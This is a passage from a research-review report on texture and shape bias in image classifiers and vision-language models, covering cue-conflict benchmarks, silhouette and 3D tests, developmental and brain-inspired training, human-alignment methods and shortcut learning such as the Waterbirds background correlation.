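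Training on both stylized and ordinary images raised shape sensitivity to 0.73. Doshi and colleagues found that stylized training barely helped when the arrangement of parts mattered, so it probably teaches networks to use outlines but not much about how parts fit together. The outline images can't separate these two abilities, since even a BagNet scored 0.24 on them, although it is restricted to patches 33 pixels wide and can't process a whole object.

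Kim and colleagues also tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an openly available counterpart of CLIP. All three showed a statistically significant preference for shape on REFINED-BIAS, but only one did on the cue-conflict images. The researchers count this as a failure of the cue-conflict test, because earlier work had led them to expect models trained on captions to rely on shape. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since the tests are meant to measure whether such models rely on shape.

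The images in REFINED-BIAS also never contain two conflicting cues. The benchmark measures how well a network can use each cue alone, so its results don't contradict the finding that networks favour texture when the two cues conflict. White outlines leave out much of what people use to see shape. Baker, Cutler and colleagues point out in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* that shading and attached shadows convey shape too.

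### Is the design of the network to blame?

*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that feed-forward CNNs, in which information flows only from input to output, remain fundamentally biased toward texture. Kayyam attributes this to their small filters, which favor local detail, and to the layers that summarize neighboring regions, which discard the exact positions that make up a global shape. In Kayyam's view, more data or better augmentation may change how a CNN behaves but not how it works. The abstract, published under the title *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, adds that researchers who report a shape bias in CNNs have usually mistaken sensitivity to local outlines for an understanding of global shape.

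Kayyam tested whether networks rely on texture or shape using images of 28 by 28 pixels. In training, every square had stripes and every circle had dots, so a network could classify every image correctly from shape or texture alone. Kayyam then swapped the textures. Accuracy fell sharply because the networks relied on texture and ignored shape, even though shape had been just as reliable in training. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, which is consistent with the result of the swap.

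This is good evidence that networks tend to learn texture first when both cues work, but it doesn't show that convolution is the cause. Kayyam also tested a plain network with no built-in focus on neighboring pixels, and it too did better with texture than with shape. Texture may have been the easier cue, because on such a small grid a square and a circle may differ by only a few pixels at the corners, while stripes or dots fill the whole object.

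CNNs can also learn overall shape when the task requires it. Hermann and colleagues trained them on large letters made of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

Kayyam's argument is stronger for the arrangement of parts. BagNets can't relate distant regions, and they fail almost completely on the visual anagrams. Doshi and colleagues also experimented on DINOv2, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and lets each patch exchange information with all the others. Its anagram score dropped sharply when they limited this exchange to nearby patches in the middle layers, but hardly changed when they allowed it only between distant ones.

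A network's design limits which arrangements it can learn to recognize, but its training strongly affects whether it learns them. Of two vision transformers of the same type and size, with similar accuracy on ImageNet, the one trained on labels scored 23.6% on the anagrams and the one trained on captions scored 77.8%.

### Texture and the category "cat"

Nothing in nature is shaped like a cat and covered in elephant skin, so neither "cat" nor "elephant" is clearly the wrong answer. Shape alone doesn't determine what people count as a cat. They don't think a cat-shaped cushion is a cat, and they say that a dog is still a dog after a surgeon makes it look like a raccoon. For manufactured things, *Beyond the Shape of Things* notes that adults name objects by both shape and function but give function priority. People use shape as evidence to identify a cat quickly, and a network that favours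 texture gives more weight to different evidence.

Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet made it classify images more as people do, which fits the idea that it has a familiar category but detects it in an unusual way. But as with the faint patterns, we can't tell from a classifier's answers whether its category is "cat" or "things with cat fur". Even after the network learned to prefer shape, its category could still be "things with cat outlines" rather than "cat".

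A network's labelling a patch of plain elephant skin "Indian elephant" also isn't very informative, because people shown such patches click on "elephant" too. They presumably mean that the skin comes from an elephant, but neither they nor the network had that answer as an option.

Insensitivity to arrangement is better evidence of an alien concept. A network that mostly detects parts would classify a jumble of ears, paws and fur as a cat, which people would not do even if they could tell that the parts came from a cat. ResNet-50 shows signs of this problem, but the networks that do well on the anagrams don't, so not all networks represent cats this way.

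## Texture and shape in larger and multimodal models

The networks that classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant had mostly learned from about a million labeled photographs. Later networks are larger and learn from far more images, often with text as well. They choose shape much more often when it conflicts with texture. But a model that prefers shape may still be poor at recognizing it, and even models that recognize shape well may make different mistakes from people.

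### Record scores in 2023

Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, built a vision transformer with more than five times as many adjustable weights as the largest earlier one. Its shape bias on cue-conflict images was 87%, compared with 20% to 30% for most models at the time and an average of 96% for people. Size may not be the only reason, because the network also learned from about 4 billion images.

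*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports even higher scores for models built to generate pictures from text. Two of these models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, generate a picture by gradually removing noise. To make them classify a picture, the researchers added noise to it and had the model reconstruct it using the prompt "A bad photo of a cat", then the same prompt with "dog", and so on. The category whose reconstruction came closest to the original counted as the model's answer. Shape bias was 99% for Imagen and 93% for Stable Diffusion, compared with 92% to 99% for individual people.

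The noise may explain much of this, since it hides fine detail such as fur more than it hides outlines. When Jaini and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on noisy photographs, its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and it reached 78% when they added noise to the test images too. But its accuracy on 17 sets of distorted or unusual images fell from 56% to 43%. So here too, a higher shape bias doesn't necessarily mean that a network recognizes shapes better.

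CLIP's shape bias was 80% with one caption per category, but 57% with 80 differently worded captions per category. Using one caption per category gave a more humanlike shape bias but much lower accuracy on the 17 image sets (55%, compared with 71%).

### Asking a model to use shape

A vision-language model joins a vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers, to a language model that answers questions about the image. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested many such models from 2023 and 2024 on the cue-conflict images. In one task, the model chose which of 16 lettered options best described the image. In the other, it wrote a short description, which a separate program matched to the nearest category.

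Shape bias averaged about 62% on the multiple-choice task (ranging from 53% to 74%) and 64% for descriptions. These scores are far above the 22% of an ordinary ResNet-50 but well below the human 96%. The cue-conflict images used to measure them are also flawed, since Kim and colleagues found that people often can't identify the textures.

Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that adding language changes how a model uses visual cues. Their comparison of each of 11 models with its own vision encoder supports this but doesn't show a general shift toward shape. Five models had a higher shape bias than their encoder and six had a lower one, with differences from −9.5 to +7.4 percentage points. Only four differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. Most of the increase in shape bias over ResNet-50 was therefore already present in the encoders, which had learned from captions.

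The researchers also tried to change the preference by rewording the question. They asked models to identify the shape or the texture, and used another language model to search for prompts that raised or lowered shape bias as much as possible. With these prompts, the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, ranged from 49% to 72%. Accuracy hardly changed, so the model probably switched between texture and shape on roughly a quarter of the images. This suggests that information about both cues reached the language model for those images, and the wording of the question affected which one it used. The search used the test images, so the prompts might work less well on new ones.

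It's less clear why the answer didn't change on the other images. In the models whose confidence the researchers could measure, nearly all of it went to a single answer. One of these models, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, usually didn't rank the other cue's category second. The language model may have discarded that cue, or the encoder may not have passed it on clearly. People are also hard to steer. When Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore shape, the participants' shape bias fell only to about 70%.

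The preference therefore partly reflects which cue determines a model's answer, since a model that answers "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin may also have detected the cat's shape.

### How the preference develops

In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) followed one openly available CLIP model through 65 rounds of training. Its texture bias peaked early, then declined as the model came to rely more on shape. Its sensitivity to noise, measured as the share of accuracy it lost on noisy images, followed the same pattern.

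However, the model became less like people at judging image quality. The researchers measured how similar its internal activity was for an original photograph and a distorted copy, then compared this with people's ratings of the copy's quality. Agreement with the ratings also peaked early in training and then fell, and it correlated with texture bias at 0.85. A network that ignores fine texture has less information for judging a slight blur, so becoming more humanlike in naming objects may make it less humanlike in judging image quality. But this result comes from a single model, and measures that all change gradually during training can correlate without one causing another.

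CLIP's training combines captions with an enormous number of images, so its results can't show whether language itself encourages the use of shape. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tested this more directly by adding language to the training of small image classifiers without adding any images. In one version, they trained the classifier to produce similar activity for categories whose descriptions a language model represents similarly. In the other, they inserted a fixed piece of a language model between the vision encoder and the final layer. Both versions relied less on texture than the same classifier trained on the same images without language. This effect may not be specific to language, since information about which categories resemble each other might help whatever its source.

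### Silhouettes

Tests that remove texture entirely measure whether a model *can* use shape. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 vision-language models on white silhouettes against black backgrounds and on the original color pictures. The hardest of its six image sets contains 1,160 Pokémon characters. The table gives the percentage of these characters that some of the models named exactly.

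| Model | Color picture | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% | 23.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 46.9% | 7.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 13.4% | 3.1% |

Baranwal and colleagues call this drop the "Texture Bias Cliff" and consider it universal, but Claude Haiku 4.5's score barely dropped. They also conclude that larger models won't solve the problem, because open models with between 1 and 26 billion weights all scored below 5% on the silhouettes. But the open models named only about 5% of the color pictures on average, so most of them didn't know the characters even in color. The open models averaged 45% on silhouettes from 20 everyday categories, such as buses and trains, compared with 64% on the original photographs.

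A silhouette also lacks color, background and every line inside the outline, so the drop isn't due to texture alone. The silhouettes were at most 200 pixels across, and a correct answer in slightly different words counted as wrong. The human comparison is weak too. The researchers say dedicated fans recognize about 70% of the first generation of Pokémon but a percentage near single digits for later generations. If so, fans would recognize only about 14% to 21% of the full set, well below GPT-4.1.

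Models do much better when they have to choose between a few familiar categories. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes from 16 categories, which ten people had already classified. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people. The vision encoders had some help from a simple classifier fitted to their internal activity, but most of the 45 were foundation models that had to answer in words. Current models can therefore recognize common objects without texture, but they have more trouble when they must recall an exact name from an outline.

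### Shape in three dimensions

A silhouette leaves out shading, which shows how a surface curves. Baker and colleagues took 100 computer models of objects such as elephants and mugs, covered each with the texture of another object, and rendered it from 12 angles. They made two versions of each picture, one with shading and the shadows that parts of the object cast on each other, and one without either.

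Five networks, three of them versions of ResNet-50, identified the shape in 35% of the flat pictures and about 46% of the shaded ones. People told to name the shape identified it in 87% and 92%, respectively. Though the networks were less accurate, most of them chose shape more often than texture, even in the flat pictures. A standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56% on the flat pictures and 69% on the shaded ones, compared with about 22% on the usual cue-conflict images, so the score again depends heavily on the images.

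The shading didn't improve people's accuracy when they saw an object from a familiar angle, but it raised their accuracy from 85% to 94% when the angle was unfamiliar. It improved the networks' accuracy in both cases, by about 12 percentage points from familiar angles and 8 from unfamiliar ones. Baker and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. But people were already 95% correct from familiar angles, which left little room for improvement.

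Retraining only the final layer of the best network, a vision transformer, raised its accuracy on the shaded pictures from 62% to at least 95%. The earlier layers must already have contained enough information to tell these shapes apart. The retraining used the same 100 objects as the test, so the network may have learned those particular objects instead of a more general way to use shape.

Texture can also show depth, because evenly spaced dots look smaller and closer together as a surface recedes. Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, showed models a folded surface covered in polka dots and asked how steeply it slanted. People underestimate the slant, but their estimates rise smoothly with it. Vision-language models mostly repeated a few round numbers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered exactly −45° for 301 of 400 pictures. All 12 recent models tested, including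 GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, were close to chance at telling whether the fold pointed toward the viewer or away. People get this right about 86% of the time.

The three open models, which the researchers could examine internally, did contain information about slant. A linear probe on the numbers passed from the vision encoder to the language model accounted for 83% to 89% of the variation in slant. Giving the models examples with correct answers didn't help them report slant, but retraining did. After 100 rounds, one model's average error had fallen from 48° to 5°. These results suggest that the models had trouble turning visual information into a number, and show that a preference for texture isn't the same as skill in using it.

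*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tests whether nine vision-language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, judge a scene by its three-dimensional layout or by how it looks in the flat image. In one scene, a cube near the camera looks too wide to pass between two objects farther away, but it would fit easily. The questions cover five relations, including which object is taller and whether one would fit through a gap, and are balanced so that the flat image suggests the right answer exactly half the time. The table gives results for the four most accurate models at medium difficulty. The last column leaves out two relations for which the questions with misleading images were also harder in other ways.

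| Model | Correct when the picture helps | Correct when it misleads | Difference on three relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 75% | 12 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 94% | 69% | 21 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 93% | 60% | 26 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 61% | 27 points |

When Dan gave Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash the objects' positions on the ground and a definition of each relation, they got 99% to 100% right. They could evidently reason about what fits through a gap, but they misjudged the positions in the picture. This looks much more like a faulty detector than an alien concept of fitting. With more time to think, GPT-5.5 also improved from 33% to 57% on misleading questions about fitting.

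When Dan had models draw the scenes from above, Claude Opus 5.5 corrected about 60% of the picture's distortion. People don't fully correct for depth either, and earlier studies found that they correct by a similar amount when looking at real scenes. GPT-5.5 corrected almost none of the distortion on the medium scenes. So at least one model may be about as accurate as people on this task.

### Making the same mistakes

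Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different images. Error consistency measures whether they fail on the same ones. If c is how often both are right or both are wrong, and e is how often this would happen by chance, then:

error consistency = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose a person and a model are each right on 80% of images. If their errors are unrelated, they should both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so their expected agreement, e, is 0.68. If their observed agreement, c, is 0.84, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

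The models that set record shape scores in 2023 didn't make humanlike errors. On the 17 image sets, Imagen's error consistency with people was 0.31, the highest of any model at the time but well below the consistency between two people. The 22-billion-parameter transformer was more accurate than Imagen (80%, compared with 71%), but its error consistency was only 0.26. The ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues trained and tested with noise had a far higher shape bias than the ordinary version, but its error consistency was lower (0.18, compared with 0.21).

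On the 80 silhouettes, Athreya and Malladi found that 34 models were more accurate than people, but only four of these matched the error consistency between people. All four were commercial models, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The open vision-language model with the most humanlike errors, LLaVA-1.5-7B, was less accurate than people. The estimates are rough, because a model that gets 95% of 80 images right makes only four mistakes. Even so, four models combined high accuracy with humanlike errors, so improving one doesn't have to worsen the other. Most of the remaining models recognized the objects more reliably than people but made mistakes on different pictures, which suggests that they rely on partly different cues even when only shape is available.

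## Brain-inspired designs and childlike training

Most of the networks described so far were trained on sharp, full-color photographs from the first step. People are born with blurry, washed-out vision, and their visual system processes an image in several stages before they recognize anything. If copying some of this makes networks classify images more like people do, then the gaps between networks and people come at least partly from how networks are usually built and trained, not from neural networks as such.

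### Seeing as a baby sees

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, collected measurements of how human vision develops from birth to age 25 and used them to filter a network's training photographs. The filtering changed in three ways as the network's simulated age rose during training. In the middle version, the age rose by two months with each pass through the images.

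The first was acuity, or sharpness. They blurred each photograph by averaging neighboring pixels, with a spread σ that depends on the image's width in pixels, w, and the acuity at that age, x:

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100 × x)

For an image 100 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600 gives a blur of 4 pixels. Normal adult acuity, 20/20, gives 0.13 pixels, which is almost no blur.

The second was contrast sensitivity, the ability to see faint differences between light and dark. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. Lu and colleagues deleted every wave weaker than a threshold T:

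T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the strength of the image's strongest wave, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is age in months. The constant β sets how severe the filter is at birth, and λ sets how quickly it relaxes. In the middle version β is 0.0001, so the filter removes every wave weaker than a ten-thousandth of the strongest when C is 0, and removes nothing once C reaches 1.

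For color vision, they mixed each photograph with a gray copy of itself and raised the share of color with age. They tested all the networks on unfiltered images.

To find out which change mattered, they trained a ResNet-50 with different combinations of the changes, using 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. The table gives shape bias on the usual cue-conflict images.

| What developed with age | Shape bias |
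|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 34% |
| Acuity | 41% |
| Acuity and color | 44% |
| Contrast sensitivity | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

Each figure comes from a single network and is the median across 16 categories, so it isn't exactly comparable with earlier scores. But the differences are large, and surprising because earlier work on childlike training had concentrated on blur. Lu and colleagues explain that blur removes fine detail but leaves faint, broad patterns that carry little information about an object's form. The contrast filter also removes those patterns, leaving mostly the strong, large-scale structure.

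A network shown the same mixture of filtered images in random order had a lower shape bias than the network shown them in developmental order. Eight other network designs, including vision transformers, also gained shape bias from the method.

Lu and colleagues chose the constants by experiment, not from biology. They tried a range of settings on a smaller image collection, found that shape bias traded off against accuracy, and picked three versions to represent the range. On the full collection, the version that favored accuracy had a shape bias of 70% and classified 65.0% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary network. The middle version lost about 4 points of accuracy, and the version that favored shape had a shape bias of 90%, within the human range. They kept these settings for other image collections and designs, but the near-human score is partly a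 result of choosing settings with the cue-conflict test in mind.

### Harder tests of the same networks

IllusionBench is a better check because it wasn't used to make the choice. In its images, the elements of a scene, such as the buildings of a medieval village, form the shape of something else, such as a cat. The shape-favoring network identified the hidden shape in 36% of these images, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14% for one trained on stylized images, although stylized training also produces a high shape bias. So the childlike training taught the network something about overall form that stylized images don't. But 36% is low for a task that Lu and colleagues say people do effortlessly (they give no human score), and the version that kept its accuracy on ordinary photographs got only 16%.

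They also report that the network beat much larger models, including GPT-4o (15%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (21%). The comparison isn't fair, though. Lu and colleagues say they told these models to look for the shape, but in the prompt they print, they ask only for the best of 1,000 ImageNet labels, so an answer that named the scene followed the instructions.

Lu and colleagues say they told these models to look for the shape, but in the prompt they print, they ask only for the best of 1,000 ImageNet labels. A model that named the scene was therefore still following the prompt.

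The results were clearer for distorted images. Lu and colleagues tested 16 kinds of distortion, such as noise, snow and heavy compression. When the distortion was severe, the middle version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate on poor image quality. As blur increased, its accuracy fell in roughly the same way as people's does.

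Childlike training reduces the sensitivity to tiny perturbations but doesn't come close to removing it. Accuracy under one standard attack rose from 11% to 39%, but the attack changed each color value by at most 0.1% of its range, a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. Adversarially trained networks did well against such attacks, though they did worse than the childlike network on some kinds of random noise.

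The closest independent test, though not a replication, is *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025). Cai, Lin and colleagues trained networks without labels on video that went from gray to color and from blurred to sharp, and trained them to represent neighboring frames similarly. They too found that order matters. On distorted images, a network that went from gray to color had a lower error score (84.8) than networks that saw the stages shuffled (87.3) or reversed (94.1).

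They then gave four networks this start, followed by ordinary training, using about 35,000 frames from a camera on one child's head. All four recognized objects in distorted frames better than networks with only ordinary training. But their shape bias was between 19% and 45%, which was at most 9 points higher than with ordinary training alone, and in one case the same. People score about 96%, although Cai and colleagues call the networks' shape bias humanlike. The test also covered only three categories. The method had no contrast filter, so the small gain fits the finding that blur and color do little by themselves. But the networks also had far less data and no labels, which could also explain the small gain.

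### A simulated visual cortex

Another approach changes the network's design instead of its training. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) compared 30 networks with recordings from macaques' primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Networks whose activity better predicted the neurons' responses were more accurate under weak adversarial attacks (a correlation of 0.85).

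They then replaced the first layers of ordinary networks with a fixed simulation of this area. It has three steps:

1. Filters respond to edges and stripes of particular widths and tilts, in proportions measured in monkeys.
2. Half of the units, modeled on "simple" cells, respond to a stripe only in the right position. The other half, modeled on "complex" cells, tolerate small shifts.
3. Random noise varies each unit's response, as it does in real neurons, with more noise when the unit is more active.

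The remaining layers learned from ImageNet in the usual way. The table compares the accuracy of three versions of ResNet-50.

| Version | Ordinary photographs | Distorted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| Simulated cortex | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |

The simulated cortex nearly matched adversarial training under attack and lost much less accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it barely helped with distortions. Much of the protection depended on the noise, without which accuracy under attack fell by 31 points. But adding only noise to a standard ResNet-50 gave less than half of the total improvement. One reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2020) supported the paper but was still "somewhat skeptical", partly because nobody had clearly explained why the design should resist attacks.

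The attacks were also weak. The most common type changed color values by at most 1/255 of their range. In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) attacked a small network with the same simulated cortex at 8/255, the standard strength for CIFAR-10. The network got 9.5% right, about as good as guessing, while an adversarially trained network got 31.5%. A second set of attacks did less damage to the noisy network, but a defense should be judged by its result against the most effective attack.

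Su and Kempe then replaced the simulated cortex with a standard mathematical filter that uses no data from monkeys, and added plain noise. This network was about as accurate on ordinary images, and it classified 20.7% of images correctly under the attack that had reduced the network with the simulated cortex to 9.5%. So a design can resist perturbations better without being more like a brain.

Biological detail seems to help more with distortions. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) found that choosing the filters evenly, instead of in the proportions found in monkeys, reduced accuracy on distorted images by a relative 9% or so. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added simulations of the retina and of the relay between the eye and the cortex.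 This raised one network's accuracy on distorted images by a relative 18%, compared with 10% for the simulated cortex alone, but lowered accuracy on clean images by a relative 4%. According to the Champalimaud Foundation's *Building an AI that "sees" like we do* (2025), the latest version of this design also matches primate vision better on a standard set of benchmarks.

Other design changes are meant specifically to make networks rely more on shape. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) tested a network whose filters sample points farther apart, so each covers a wider area. It was 3.1 points more accurate than a standard network on sketches and 2.1 points more accurate on silhouettes, but 26.5 points less accurate on dog breeds. Changing a different kind of layer, which needs less computation, raised accuracy by 1.7 points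 on traffic signs but lowered it by 12.8 points on dog breeds. People also use a dog's coat to tell its breed, so a network that relies more on shape and less on texture doesn't necessarily become more humanlike.

### Learning from human judgments

Researchers can also train networks on data about how people see. In an online game called ClickMe, people marked the parts of a picture that matter for recognizing the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) added these attention maps to a network's training. The network's attention then explained 88% of the variation in the human maps, up from 63%, and it classified images more accurately.

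The "neural harmonizer", from *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022), extends this idea. It calculates how strongly each pixel affects the network's decision, compares the resulting map with the human one at several levels of detail, and adds the difference to the loss. This trains the network to classify the picture correctly and to rely on the same parts of it that people do.

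Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, attacked 283 networks to see whether harmonization changes how they fail. Among ordinary networks, the more accurate ones took larger perturbations to fool, but those perturbations fell less on the parts of the image people use. Harmonized networks did better on both counts. A harmonized ResNet-50 could be fooled by perturbations about 60% as large as those needed for an adversarially trained one, but it was 14% more accurate on ImageNet. Successful attacks on harmonized networks tended to distort features such as a monkey's face and leave the background alone.

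Still, the attacks succeeded on every image and every network. Attention maps also show where people look for evidence but not what they find there. A network could attend to the monkey's face and still classify it by the texture of the fur. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the improvement carries over to a second collection of human maps, which rules out simple memorization of the first but doesn't show which features the network uses in the places it attends to.

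Similarity judgments reveal more about the categories themselves. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) used a task in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. Most people shown a fox, a starfish and a cat pick the starfish. Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that many networks pick the cat because of superficial features such as background color and texture.

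The existing human judgments covered only a few thousand pictures, too few to retrain a large network directly. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore worked in three steps:

1. They froze a large pretrained network and fitted a simple adjustment to its output, so that its similarities matched people's judgments.
2. They used this "teacher" to judge millions of new sets of three pictures.
3. They trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's judgments.

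In a test on new human judgments, when the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original networks agreed with the majority human answer 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. After training, they agreed 66% to 69% of the time. Individual people agreed with each other only 62% of the time, but matching the majority, as the networks had to do, is easier. The networks also became less certain on the questions that took people longer to answer, although they had never trained on response times.

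The change had effects beyond this task. One network originally represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, which share their colors and backgrounds. After training, it represented them as similar to other animals. Networks also usually learned new categories better from a single example, and accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. ImageNet-A contains no perturbations designed to fool networks, so this gain doesn't show that the networks resist them.

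### Humanlike categories or blocked cues

The contrast filter hides much of the texture early in training, so the network has to start with outlines, and its shape bias shows that it keeps using them. The network's answers alone can't show whether it has learned a more human category or only a different cue.

The shuffled images hid the same cues just as often, so the effect of order shows that the training does more than hide cues for a while. Early learning seems to affect what a network learns later. This might also be true of babies, but it can't fully explain the human preference for shape. The 17-month-olds in the naming experiment already had months of visual experience, but they came to rely on shape only after learning names for objects that matched in shape.

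If the training produced humanlike categories, the improvement should extend to tests that have little to do with the hidden cues. So far it does only in part. The networks resist many distortions, but they find only a minority of hidden shapes and have shown resistance only to extremely small attacks. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether people can recognize the networks' metamers, or whether the networks can tell apart two animals made from the same pieces. Those tests would be more informative than another shape-bias score, because a network can pass the cue-conflict test by using outlines of parts.

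The similarity training is the best evidence for humanlike categories, because it changes which things a network treats as alike and therefore what it infers from a new example. A network that learns "animal" from one lizard and extends it to a dog but not a leaf has gained part of what "concept" means in this report. In the first step of the training, a simple adjustment to a frozen network brought its agreement with people to 62%, close to the 67% that the inconsistency of human answers allows. Most of the information needed for humanlike groupings must therefore already have been in the network, but ordinary training had put little pressure on it to organize the information that way.

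## Spurious correlations: lacking a concept or not using it

Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network can learn to answer "cow" whenever it detects grass. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls such a rule a shortcut, because it works on the usual data but fails when an accidental pattern in that data is missing. The network may never have learned what a cow looks like, or it may have learned this quite well but given more weight to the missing grass. Experimenters have been able to tell which in several cases.

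### Rules that pass the usual tests

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use location, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but performed at chance when the positions changed. A person would have used shape, but nothing in the training pictures favored shape over location.

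Relying on a shortcut differs from overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training examples and fails on new ones of the same sort. Developers catch overfitting by testing on examples they held back at random. A network that relies on a shortcut passes that test, because the held-back pictures contain the same regularity.

Shortcuts also needn't be non-robust features. People can see the grass, and a tiny perturbation won't remove it. A network that relies on it makes mistakes when cows appear elsewhere, even in unaltered pictures.

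Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had higher rates than others. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and 40% of the patients at one have pneumonia but only 2% at the other. A program that flags every scan from the first hospital will catch 95% of the cases without using any information about the lungs, though it will raise many false alarms.

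Animals take shortcuts too. Rats once seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in color, despite their poor color vision. They were smelling the paint, and when the experimenters controlled for smell, the apparent ability disappeared. Geirhos and colleagues propose that we shouldn't credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its success. This rule helps us avoid crediting networks with abilities they lack, but it can also lead us to overlook abilities they have, since a network that takes a shortcut may have the ability as well.

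### Birds on the wrong background

A standard test of this is Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures (5%) show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of this collection with more or fewer mismatches, then tested each network on pictures with backgrounds and on the same kinds of birds against plain gray. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group of pictures it classified least accurately, such as waterbirds on land.

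| Training pictures with a matching background | Hardest group, with backgrounds | Hardest group, plain gray |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was never trained on mismatched pictures, and it did worse than chance on the hardest ones. But when the background was removed, it was right 94% of the time without retraining. This showed that the network could recognize the birds, whereas removing the smell had revealed that the rats lacked color vision.

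Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a whole picture is roughly the sum of its scores for the background alone and the bird alone. If a duck adds 2 points in favor of "waterbird" and a forest adds 3 points against, the network classifies the picture as "landbird". It has responded correctly to the duck but given the forest too much weight.

However, these networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of birds. They may have acquired the ability there, so the result doesn't show that a network would learn about birds from Waterbirds alone.

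### Why training prefers the easy cue

In a common form of training, each example adds −ln p to the loss, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right label. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and 95% of backgrounds match. A network that guesses has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A network that uses only the background, with 95% confidence, has a loss of:

−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20

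The background alone therefore removes about 70% of the loss. To reduce the rest, the network has to learn about birds or memorize the exceptions. If every background matches, the background can remove nearly all the loss, leaving little pressure to learn anything else.

How easy a feature is to learn depends partly on the network's design. A convolutional network wouldn't have learned the locations of the stars and moons, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues add that the usual training algorithms favor simple functions. They also point to a similar effect in animals, which sometimes fail to learn a new signal for food when they already know an equally reliable one.

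Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether the easy cue can stop a network from learning the harder one. They trained networks from scratch on pictures with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, which determined the right answer, showed another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks relied on the top half and got 0% right on the hardest group of mismatched pictures.

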